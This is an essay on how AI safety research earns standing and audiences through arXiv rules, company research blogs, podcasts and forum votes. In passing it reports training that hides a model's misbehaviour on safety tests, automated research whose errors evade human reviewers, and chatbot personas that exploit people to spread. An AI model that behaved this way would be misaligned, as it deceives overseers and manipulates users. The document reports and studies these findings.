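Publishing on arXiv or an AI company's research blog is harder than starting a newsletter, which anyone with an email address can do. A first arXiv post requires another researcher's support, and a post on a company's blog usually requires a job there, a fellowship or a collaborator on the staff. ArXiv's checks are fairly light, and outsiders often can't tell what a company has checked. Even so, readers tend to assume that someone has checked work in either place.

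### Getting onto arXiv

Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes there in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, an email address from a university or other reputable research institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, called the change an attempt to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions. Authors who have already posted in the same section of arXiv are exempt.

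Researchers without an institution also had to find an endorser under the old rule, so the change mostly affects people who have a university address but don't know anyone in the field, such as a student interested in AI safety at a university where nobody works on it. Forum contacts can help them find an endorser, and in 2022 one LessWrong user was already offering to help strangers get endorsements.

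arXiv has a stricter test for endorsing mathematicians automatically. According to *Math Endorsement*, they need an institutional address and must also have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Endorsement is meant to verify that contributors belong to the scientific community, according to the same page. An endorser therefore judges the person and doesn't vouch for the paper's results.

*Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that this system unfairly disadvantages some people. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, but arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposes a provisional route in which arXiv itself would review a newcomer's submission. That would help people without contacts, but arXiv gets about 24,000 submissions a month and has only about 30 staff.

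Volunteer moderators check that each submission is the kind of research arXiv accepts, but they don't peer-review it. Authors list a paper under one or more subject classes, such as machine learning or computers and society. Choosing several classes can bring more readers, but then the moderators of each class can object.

An author who leaves obvious AI errors in an arXiv paper risks a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of invented references and leftover chatbot notes telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Unlike LessWrong's detector, which looks for AI-written prose, arXiv's rule covers unchecked output, so an author who drafts with AI and carefully corrects the result is unlikely to be suspended. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted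 that arXiv could police it at scale.

arXiv also now requires a full English version of every paper. Physics Today puts the share of submissions in other languages at about 1 percent.

### Surveys and position papers

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors must supply proof of this, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it, according to The Decoder. In its announcement, quoted by 404 Media, arXiv complained that the papers flooding in were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It may extend the rule to other fields if they have the same problem.

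arXiv's peer-review requirement keeps out a lot of AI safety writing. A survey of methods for detecting deception in models would first need approval from a journal or conference. So would a paper that proposes a research agenda, calls for a new law or argues that some safety plan can't work. Papers that report new experiments or proofs can still be posted without peer review. But much of the writing that earned people a reputation on the forums was argument, and something like Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" would now have to pass peer review before it could be posted to arXiv.

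In 2022, a LessWrong commenter who knew arXiv's moderation well advised submitting conceptual or philosophical pieces to the computers and society class. That class is part of computer science, so the new rule covers it, and the advice no longer works for pieces that the moderators consider position papers.

arXiv's computer science section takes position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, and its moderators decide which papers count as position papers. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues posted a paper to arXiv arguing that automated alignment research could go badly wrong. Either a journal or conference had already accepted the paper, or the moderators classed it as ordinary research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also presents the argument on its website.

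Oddly, the rule means readers can now infer more from an arXiv listing about a position paper than about an experimental one. If the moderators apply the rule properly, a position paper in the computer science section has passed peer review, while an experimental paper may have had no outside readers.

### Whether forum posts belong on arXiv

A 2022 LessWrong post urged alignment researchers to put their best forum work on arXiv as well. Its author thought most LessWrong posts didn't belong there but many research posts did. Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, covers arXiv and shows how often others have cited a paper. Some newsletters and websites also pick out new arXiv papers for their readers. The author expected a paper with citations to attract more readers, some of whom would cite it in turn.

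Commenters added other reasons. One had written research summaries for government and industry, and had almost always left out work that Google Scholar or a research repository didn't index. This is probably the best argument for arXiv, because even a forum post with high karma would usually be left out of such a summary. Another commenter thought that a machine-learning paper looks more credible if it cites arXiv than if it cites LessWrong.

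The post's author estimated that submitting would take less than an hour if everything went well. Some people had spent far longer. One wrote a forum post in under 20 hours, then spent 89 hours turning it into a paper, and a co-author spent another 20 to 60. The co-author thought the extra explanation, figures and citations had improved the work, but that the time spent on academic style and page margins was wasted.

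Turning another post into a paper took about 100 extra hours. The post was on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it. The paper got 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more after that, and the person who had pushed for it thought the exposure was well worth the work.

arXiv twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, where a model suddenly learns to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. He first submitted his forum post as a PDF, which arXiv rejected as a "blog post", although one of its moderators reportedly liked the research. He then paid someone about $200 to format it like a proper paper. arXiv rejected that version too, without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being.

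Other people's experiences varied. One mathematician had posted 28 papers without trouble, each taking less than 15 minutes to submit. One commenter accused the moderators of hating independent researchers without PhDs, but a second had posted papers without an affiliation and had no problems. The second commenter guessed that arXiv would rarely object to anything with more than about 100 upvotes on LessWrong. That may be true of objections to content, but Nanda's first rejection was over the format.

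Writers who move to arXiv also give up some of the informality they like about forums. One author hired someone to turn his introductory series on brain-like AI into a PDF, and arXiv rejected it. He didn't know why, but suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone, the funny pictures or the lack of mathematics. In a related discussion, a researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong said that waiting for peer review, when comments could serve the same purpose, slowed the exchange of ideas enormously. A supporter of arXiv replied that authors could skip the journal and post a preprint, but admitted that they would get less feedback.

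Posting in both places avoids most of this loss, since researchers can cite the arXiv version while the jokes and comment thread stay on the forum. It doesn't save any time, though, and under the 2025 rule it no longer works for most essays.

### Counting safety papers

A safety paper can easily go unnoticed on arXiv, which receives about 24,000 submissions a month, or 800 a day. Some recent months have passed 30,000. In the spring of 2022, Kirchner and colleagues found 707 alignment papers on arXiv from several years of research, fewer than the site now receives in a day.

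Since arXiv has no category for alignment, any count of safety papers depends on which studies the person counting chooses to include. A study of chatbots that flatter their users, for example, could be safety research or ordinary product testing.

Without its own category, the field is also hard to follow through arXiv's listings, so readers rely on other people to pick out papers. One commenter on the 2022 post was starting a weekly list of arXiv papers that seemed important for alignment. Large accounts on X now do similar work for AI as a whole, and the papers they share tend to get more citations.

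### Who gets onto a laboratory's blog

A company's research blog doesn't take submissions from the public. The company's researchers choose what to study, their colleagues review drafts, and the company decides what to publish and which results to promote on its main website. Readers can't tell how many studies the company dropped, or whether it dropped them because the results were weak or because they were embarrassing.

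Anthropic has two research sites of this kind. The Alignment Science blog carries shorter reports and full papers on how to make models behave as intended. Transformer Circuits publishes long articles by the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. These articles include interactive charts, which wouldn't work in a PDF on arXiv.

Outsiders can appear on the Alignment Science blog if they work with Anthropic's staff, often through the Anthropic Fellows Program. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that repairs safety failures in other models. Zhang was a fellow, Sleight worked at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Benton worked at Anthropic. Becoming a fellow can help newcomers in the way that promotion to the Alignment Forum helped earlier ones, because in both cases established researchers put their work in front of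 specialists.

Some of this work then reaches a much larger audience. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did part of the research for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in the fellowship program. The paper describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic promoted the work on its main site with a more accessible article, *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

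Company researchers can also study things that nobody else can access. In a post about its own production training, Anthropic reported that training a model on situations similar to a safety test improved the model's behaviour on that test, but not on separate audits. Such training could therefore hide misbehaviour without removing much of it. This is a useful warning, and it shows that the blog publishes some results that are awkward for the company. Outsiders can't repeat the training to confirm the finding.

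OpenAI has a blog for its alignment researchers' reports and puts larger announcements on its main site. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have a blog on Medium and also post on the Alignment Forum, where people outside the company can criticize the work in the comments. Readers can use those criticisms to judge the work, but a company's own website usually doesn't include them.

### Gurnee and colleagues and their invited critics

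*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the internal states that a model can put into words. It appeared on Transformer Circuits in July, and Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a tiny change in the model's internal state would, on average, affect what the model says at that point or later:

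$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its final-layer state at the same or a later position. The average is over many positions in 1,000 sample prompts. Multiplying an internal state by $J_\ell$, then decoding the result the way the model decodes its final layer, gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say.

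In one experiment, researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it was reading a Spanish passage. When asked about the passage, Claude said it was in French and named the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The researchers relate this division to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

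The researchers thank 23 people outside their team for comments on earlier versions. Anthropic also invited three commentaries from outside experts and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentators are Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, four researchers who study AI consciousness, and Nanda, who now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

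Before the article was published, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with one of its authors, and it changed partly in response. They objected that it didn't show ideas entering the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as they do in people. The revised article included an analysis in which the model, given ambiguous evidence, switched quickly to one interpretation. They also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, since people can hold only about three or four things in mind. A further analysis found only about six coherent ideas among the 25 concepts.

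The consciousness researchers admired the work but didn't consider the case for a global workspace conclusive. In the usual version of the theory, the workspace connects separate specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown that Claude has any.

Nanda repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got the same main results. He was convinced that models keep intermediate steps of their reasoning in a shared internal space, but he was less sure of the finer details and declined to judge the comparison with the brain. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the model just represents a general idea of Frenchness that leads to both "France" and "Paris", but follow-up experiments by the original researchers counted against it.

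Journals rarely show readers this much commentary, because referees are usually anonymous and their reports often stay private. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. Dehaene and Naccache also have an interest in a result that supports their own theory. Nanda's replication is the strongest check, because he works for a competitor and tested a model that Anthropic didn't make. Anthropic's researchers also released their code, and *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduced a small example on an open model.

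### Chen and colleagues in three versions

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. They worked on the study in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who led the 2022 count of alignment posts and papers, now works at Anthropic.

For each of ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt involved about 30 minutes of training. Its score was the share of the gap it closed between the model's result before retraining and a perfect result.

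The agents had their own forum, where they posted their methods and results, and a leaderboard ranked the methods by test score instead of votes. In a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed was 23.3 percent with the forum and 17.1 percent without it. Chen and colleagues tried each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

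On the Alignment Science blog, the same study has a bolder title, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which adds "reliably" and omits the limit to well-characterized failures. The arXiv conclusion describes the methods as "largely preserving" the models' general capabilities, but the blog's conclusion leaves out "largely". Anthropic went further on its main site, claiming that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

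An appendix to the blog version doesn't support that claim very well. After retraining, the models scored lower for following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check for lost abilities would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say in the appendix that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that nothing changed.

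The company's summary also compares the agents' 85 percent on deception with 20 percent for human researchers, but the 20 percent is an average across six people's proposals. According to the same page, the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal. If both comparisons use the same scores, that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released model closed 72 percent. The paper compares those 2,400 examples with two published training pipelines for open models, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million.

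Anthropic's summary calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own production procedure. If that means 15,000 times fewer examples, the production procedure used about 36 million. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, and the comparison is hardly fair if the production procedure also has to do much more than fix ten problems.

Chen and colleagues thank ten people for feedback but didn't publish it. One of the ten is Bowkis, whose own paper warns that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, partly because pressure to score well leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues answer that their tasks are comparatively safe to automate because tests can measure success. Readers would benefit from knowing whether Bowkis agreed. Outsiders can use the released code to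 repeat the experiments on open models, but they can't repeat the one on the early version of Opus 4.8.

Some of Anthropic's other documents have had a public review by a named organisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of the company's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it expected Anthropic to correct the report's account of a staff survey, because one respondent had never directly given an answer that the report relied on. Chen and colleagues' readers would benefit from a similarly specific review.

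### What each mark is worth

These marks of quality come from different people and arrive at very different speeds.

| Mark | Who gives it | When it usually comes | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv listing | Volunteer moderators | Within days | Whether the results are right |
| Peer review | A journal's or conference's referees | After months | What the referees doubted, if their reports are private |
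| Citations | Authors of later papers | Over years | Whether those authors agree with the work or only use its data |
| A company's name | The employer | On publication | What the company left out |
| Forum karma | Readers who vote | Within hours or days | Whether the voters could check the work |

Of these marks of standing, only peer review normally requires people independent of the authors to read the paper closely first. It comes too late to help readers judge a result that people are discussing this week, and referees sometimes miss errors.

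Citations are more useful than karma with people outside the field, who may never have heard of it. In AI research, citations don't depend much on peer review. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite more than twenty works as arXiv preprints. A citation count is a poor guide to a new paper, though, because hardly anyone has had time to cite it.

A company's name draws attention to its research before anyone outside has read it. Readers have good reason to take the name seriously because the large AI companies employ many capable researchers and have models that nobody else can study. The name is least helpful when a result makes the company look good. Chen and colleagues' study was listed on arXiv, posted on the Alignment Science blog and promoted on Anthropic's main site without anyone independent having to approve its results.

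## How podcasts and video choose whom to make known

A researcher can submit a post to LessWrong or a paper to arXiv, but needs a host's invitation to appear on a podcast. The host can put someone in front of a large audience without waiting for voters, moderators or referees. Listeners hear the guest think aloud for an hour or more, often under questioning, and get a fuller sense of the person than a paper gives.

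YouTube, TikTok and the podcast apps control how videos and episodes are ranked. AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected its first full-length video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The video, about the AI 2027 scenario, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025, and only about 4 percent of its traffic came from outside YouTube. The team thought testing different titles and thumbnails after release was crucial.

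Clips reach people who wouldn't watch a full interview. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View, also posts extracts from other people's interviews on TikTok. He reported in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025) that his most viewed clip, of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched to the end, and some 11,000 then followed Trazzi's account. A clip can therefore build an audience for the person who posts it as well as for the speaker.

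### Four programmes

| Programme | Who gets invited | Format | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | People whose work the host wants to study | Long interviews on AI, history and science | Mainly advertisers |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Mostly people who work on AI or other large risks | Interviews with a median length of 2 hours 20 minutes | The nonprofit's donors |
| AXRP | Researchers with technical work to explain | Detailed interviews, often about particular papers | Grants and listeners' donations |
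| Doom Debates | People willing to argue about whether AI will kill everyone | Debates and interviews | Partly the host, through unpaid work |

Dwarkesh Patel's show is by far the best known of the four. He had more than a million YouTube subscribers by December 2025, according to Mercury (2025), a financial company that hosted a talk by him. In a progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he usually turns down the many great people who ask to come on. His test is whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparation. He says his audience cares very little about fame, and his most popular guest is a historian, Sarah Paine.

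Patel (2026) says in *How I prep for interviews* that he spends about a week preparing for each guest. Hosts can need introductions too, and Patel's preparation earned him one that got the show started. His first guest, the economist Bryan Caplan, came on when Patel had no audience, enjoyed being asked questions he hadn't heard before, and recommended the show to Tyler Cowen, another well-known economist.

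Advertisers pay Patel for the kind of listeners he has as well as the number. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, has advertised on his show to reach people it might hire. He has considered paid subscriptions, partly because each advertisement took him a day or more to make. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site warned that a paywall could make guests less willing to travel, since they would reach only a tenth of the audience.

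The 80,000 Hours Podcast had released 338 episodes since 2017 at the last count by Play Podcasts, a podcast directory. According to 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon*, its guests that year included former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, METR founder Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. It also interviewed people from outside AI safety, such as the British political journalist Ian Dunt.

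AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is more specialized. Its host, Daniel Filan, is an AI safety researcher and can ask about methods or proofs that most of Patel's listeners couldn't follow. An appearance there is less likely to make a guest famous, but its listeners are more likely to be able to judge the work.

Liron Shapira started Doom Debates to argue about AI risk in public, often with people who disagree with him. His guests have included Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund thought that interview was valuable even if few people saw it, because it put Buterin's views on record.

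### Yudkowsky in 2023 and Cotra in 2026

In February 2023, Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. They called the episode "We're All Gonna Die". Most of their listeners had probably never visited LessWrong. Within two months, TIME had published his article and he had given long interviews to Patel and to Lex Fridman, who has one of the largest technology podcasts.

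The Bankless interview may have helped bring about Yudkowsky's later invitations, but ChatGPT was less than three months old and many hosts were looking for guests to talk about AI. The podcast introduced him to a new audience, though he had been writing about the subject for two decades and was already well known in the field.

Three years later, on 17 February 2026, the 80,000 Hours Podcast released an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who was already known in the field for her forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. In it, she says that the world of 2050 may differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers (Wiblin, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*). Unlike the Bankless audience, most of her listeners had chosen a podcast about such questions.

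The EA Forum post announcing the episode got 35 karma. That is respectable for an announcement, but it's almost useless for estimating how many people listened, because they could play the episode on YouTube or Spotify without opening the forum.

### The price of a viewer's attention

Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants through Manifund, worked with Chen to estimate how much attention AI safety channels get for their money. They subtitled the study *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, after the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM), and they divide the total by what the channel costs:

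$$\frac{\text{QAVM}}{\$}=\frac{\text{views}\times\text{length}\times\text{share watched}\times Q_a\times Q_f\times Q_m}{\text{cost in dollars}}$$

$Q_a$ is the value of the audience, where a person chosen at random from the world counts as 1. $Q_f$ measures how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. $Q_m$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message agrees with the evaluator's values.

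Costs include a fair wage for unpaid work, and any revenue is subtracted from them. By this method, The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, for a net cost of about $250,000. A channel that broke even would have a net cost of zero and so an infinite score, and Abramovitch admits that revenue somewhat breaks his formula.

Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos and that ten years of work had cost $1 million. That is 31.6 minutes per dollar, or about 379 after multiplying by the total quality weight of 12.

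Miles then replied with better data. YouTube's figures for his channel came to 46.4 million minutes. Adding an estimate for the many videos he had presented for Computerphile, a popular computing channel, brought the total to 121.2 million, even without his earliest work. His grants totaled only about $300,000. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

| Inputs for Miles | Minutes per dollar | After the weight of 12 |
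|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 32 | 379 |
| His channel's own data, $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| With later Computerphile videos, $1 million | 121 | 1,455 |
| With later Computerphile videos, $300,000 in grants | 404 | 4,849 |

The last row is probably too favorable because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and Computerphile's production costs, though he also spent some of the grant money on other projects. The result varies more than twelvefold even if everyone accepts the quality weights.

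AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money, did best in the original ranking, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth because it had spent $4.4 million. Doom Debates was near the bottom. Abramovitch and Chen concluded that a good channel delivers 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10.

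One commenter thought that counting minutes favoured long videos, and ranked the same channels by views per dollar. The commenter also calculated a combined score, the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel. Neither measure uses the quality weights.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
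| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Some of these numbers are also wrong. The FLI row uses the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, but Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast. He also noted that the study assumed viewers watch a third of a video when it had no better data, while his own most viewed podcasts averaged 12 percent. If that is typical, the study's estimate of minutes watched for some long interviews is nearly three times the actual figure.

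### The dispute over the weights

Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok clips a quality weight of 0.1, mostly because he thought they conveyed little and reached a poor audience. Trazzi calculated a weight of about 1, arguing that more than half of his viewers lived in rich countries and that his most successful clips ran for several minutes. He had first claimed a weight nearly twice as high, but he halved the fidelity score used to calculate it after Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could score so high.

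The study had also undercounted the clips' watch time about tenfold. With the corrected figure, the clips delivered 160 raw minutes per dollar, even at the higher cost Abramovitch preferred. That becomes 16 adjusted minutes with his weight and about 160 with Trazzi's, so whether the clips look like a good investment depends on the weight.

Miles's high weight is based on a small survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and reports that everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But Abramovitch met about 46 of them at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a local social event. Trazzi thought Miles came to mind partly because for years he was almost the only person making such videos.

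Nobody in that survey named Patel, and Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes are about AI safety. Chen disagreed because Patel's audience includes heads of state and executives. Chen's point matters more for a researcher who wants to become known, since one episode with Patel could make a guest better known than twenty on a channel that covers only safety.

Other commenters questioned whether viewer minutes were worth measuring. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, though the second adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less. AI in Context's team has guessed that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading 80,000 Hours' website.

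Counting what viewers do would be more informative than counting views. A video by the channel Siliconversations urged people to email their representatives about AI. It got 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails. A collaboration between Rational Animations and a campaign group reached far more people but produced fewer emails. Emails are a poor measure of an interview with a researcher, though, which might instead lead to a job offer or to a student changing careers years later.

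Shapira objected that the method penalizes young channels, because most of the value of Doom Debates lies in the chance that it becomes much bigger. That is a fair point about investment, but every new channel can make it. Abramovitch counted only past viewing, which at least treats them all alike.

The study was also of practical use to Chen and Abramovitch. In the newsletter version, they disclose that AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators. Mox later advertised such a fellowship by promising about 120 viewer minutes per dollar.

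### How many people start with a podcast

The best survey evidence is about effective altruism. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 percent of respondents first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5 percent from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 percent from a book, article or blog post. Podcasts had become more common as a first source, while LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blogs had become less common.

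That is consistent with a shift from forums to podcasts, and the change began before ChatGPT could have caused it. But these are shares of a total, so LessWrong's share could fall because other routes grew. The categories also overlap, since someone who discovered the movement through the 80,000 Hours Podcast might choose "80,000 Hours".

The survey's researchers once went through the written answers to see which podcasts people meant. Sam Harris, a writer whose show covers subjects from meditation to politics, accounted for 62.6 percent of the podcasts named, so his show, which has a broad audience, had introduced more people to the movement than all the specialist shows together. At least 144 people named him, which implies about 230 podcast mentions in all.

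Bankless and Harris were both useful because their listeners hadn't gone looking for the subject. But these answers don't show how many people first heard of AI safety this way. Someone might, for example, hear about charity from Harris in 2018 and about AI risk from a friend in 2023.

### Errors, fluency and fame

A guest can make a false claim in a long interview without anyone noticing, because even a host who has prepared for a week knows less about the subject than the guest, and most listeners know less than the host. Patel has complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that guests often can't answer complicated questions well on the spot. He has also wondered how listeners can learn from an interview if he didn't learn much from it himself.

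Speaking well under those conditions is a different skill from doing good research. One guide for podcast guests assumes that most of the audience is only half listening and advises preparing a pitch of under 100 words. It also warns against simplifying an idea so much that it damages the idea's reputation. A careful researcher who needs ten minutes to think, or who isn't comfortable in English, will come across worse than a confident one with a weaker argument.

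Hosts also have good reasons to invite people who are already known. They can be more confident that a known guest speaks well, and someone who has been on five other shows is still new to a sixth audience. Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans, for instance, also appeared on The Cognitive Revolution. Patel's choice of Paine shows that a host with a large following can ignore fame when choosing guests, but the host still needs to have come across the person's work.

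A tougher interview may expose more mistakes. After Patel's combative conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, people online argued about whether Patel was a good host, according to *Dwarkesh, Lex, & Ezra*. Powerful guests can choose friendlier shows, so a host who challenges them risks losing them, a risk a LessWrong commenter doesn't face.

### Transcripts and debates

Podcasts leave a record that critics can use. The 80,000 Hours Podcast published a transcript of Cotra's interview, so a reader can search it for a claim and quote it exactly. LessWrong carried a transcript of the Bankless interview within days, and about a month later the alignment researcher Quintin Pope posted a long reply there that answered Yudkowsky's arguments one at a time. Debates allow faster criticism, because an opponent can object while the audience is still listening.

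These checks work best when a guest is important enough for someone to spend days on a rebuttal. Most episodes never get one, and people who heard the original on YouTube may not see a correction on LessWrong. A debate reaches the same audience as the claim, but it favors quick answers, and the person who is right may need longer than the other side to explain why. Shows could ask a specialist to check the transcript and then put corrections in the episode's description, where at least some listeners would see them.

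## Whether forum votes still filter work that spreads elsewhere

LessWrong's voters no longer seem to decide which AI safety work reaches a wide audience. If they did, they would usually upvote a piece before it became popular elsewhere, but only one of four prominent works from 2025 and 2026 started on the forum. That work, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), described chatbot personas that seemed to use people to spread themselves. The other three came out on their authors' own websites or on arXiv.

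| Work | Where it came out first | What spread it | When LessWrong users could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Its own website, April 2025 | Podcasts, newsletters, X, YouTube and the press | After the website opened |
| Emergent misalignment | arXiv, February 2025 | X, and later a journal | At about the same time |
| "The Rise of Parasitic AI" | LessWrong, 11 September 2025 | LessWrong, a narrated version and outside blogs | From the start |
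| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Dario Amodei's own essay, September 2026 | Replies on X and news reports | After he had published it |

### AI 2027's audience

AI 2027 tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research until its systems surpass people at everything. The AI Futures Project published it on a dedicated website built with Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. LessWrong's staff therefore contributed to its success, but the site's voters did not. Habryka gave Lightcone about 30 percent of the credit for AI 2027's impact, while the AI Futures Project's own estimates were closer to 15 percent.

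Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about the scenario for more than two and a half hours. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the interview, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

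By December, the website's audience for the year was about as big as LessWrong's.

| | AI 2027's website, 2025 | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | about 5 million | 4.2 million in 2025 |
| Page views | about 10 million | 22 million in 2025 |
| Reading time | about 745,000 hours | about 200,000 hours in an earlier year |

People spent about two and a half times as long on AI 2027 as on LessWrong in 2025, even if LessWrong's reading time rose by half that year. Habryka also guessed that around 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, such as a news story or a video. That guess is much less certain than the reading-time comparison, and he was presenting the project as one reason to donate. The two most popular videos had about 9 million and 4 million views.

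Kokotajlo posted only the first half of *AI 2027* on LessWrong. In the post, he urged people to read the scenario on its website instead, where a dashboard changed as they scrolled, and said he looked forward to their comments. Manuel, a reader, posted a link and a summary on the EA Forum with Kokotajlo's permission. Votes could affect how many forum users saw these posts, but the scenario was already public and could reach people in other ways.

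The forum had helped Kokotajlo much earlier, when he posted "What 2026 Looks Like" there in 2021. This year-by-year forecast became his most popular post, and Alexander opened Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with it. Alexander joked that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed some misses. For example, Kokotajlo had predicted American limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. The forecast's accuracy was a better reason to trust Kokotajlo than its karma, but fewer people might have known about it without the forum. His time at OpenAI gave journalists another reason to listen to him.

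### What the forums caught

Kokotajlo's team had collected criticism privately before publication, in Google Docs where Habryka saw comments from dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, on successive drafts. He thought it was the most intense review of any big writing project he had seen. But almost none of those reviewers looked at the write-up of the timelines model, which estimated when AI would reach certain abilities.

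After publication, critics on LessWrong, the EA Forum and Reddit noticed that part of this model gave nearly the same answer however capable AI was at the start. This can happen when a model assumes that each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. Even infinitely many doublings then take only five years:

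$$6\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{6}{1-0.9}=60\text{ months}$$

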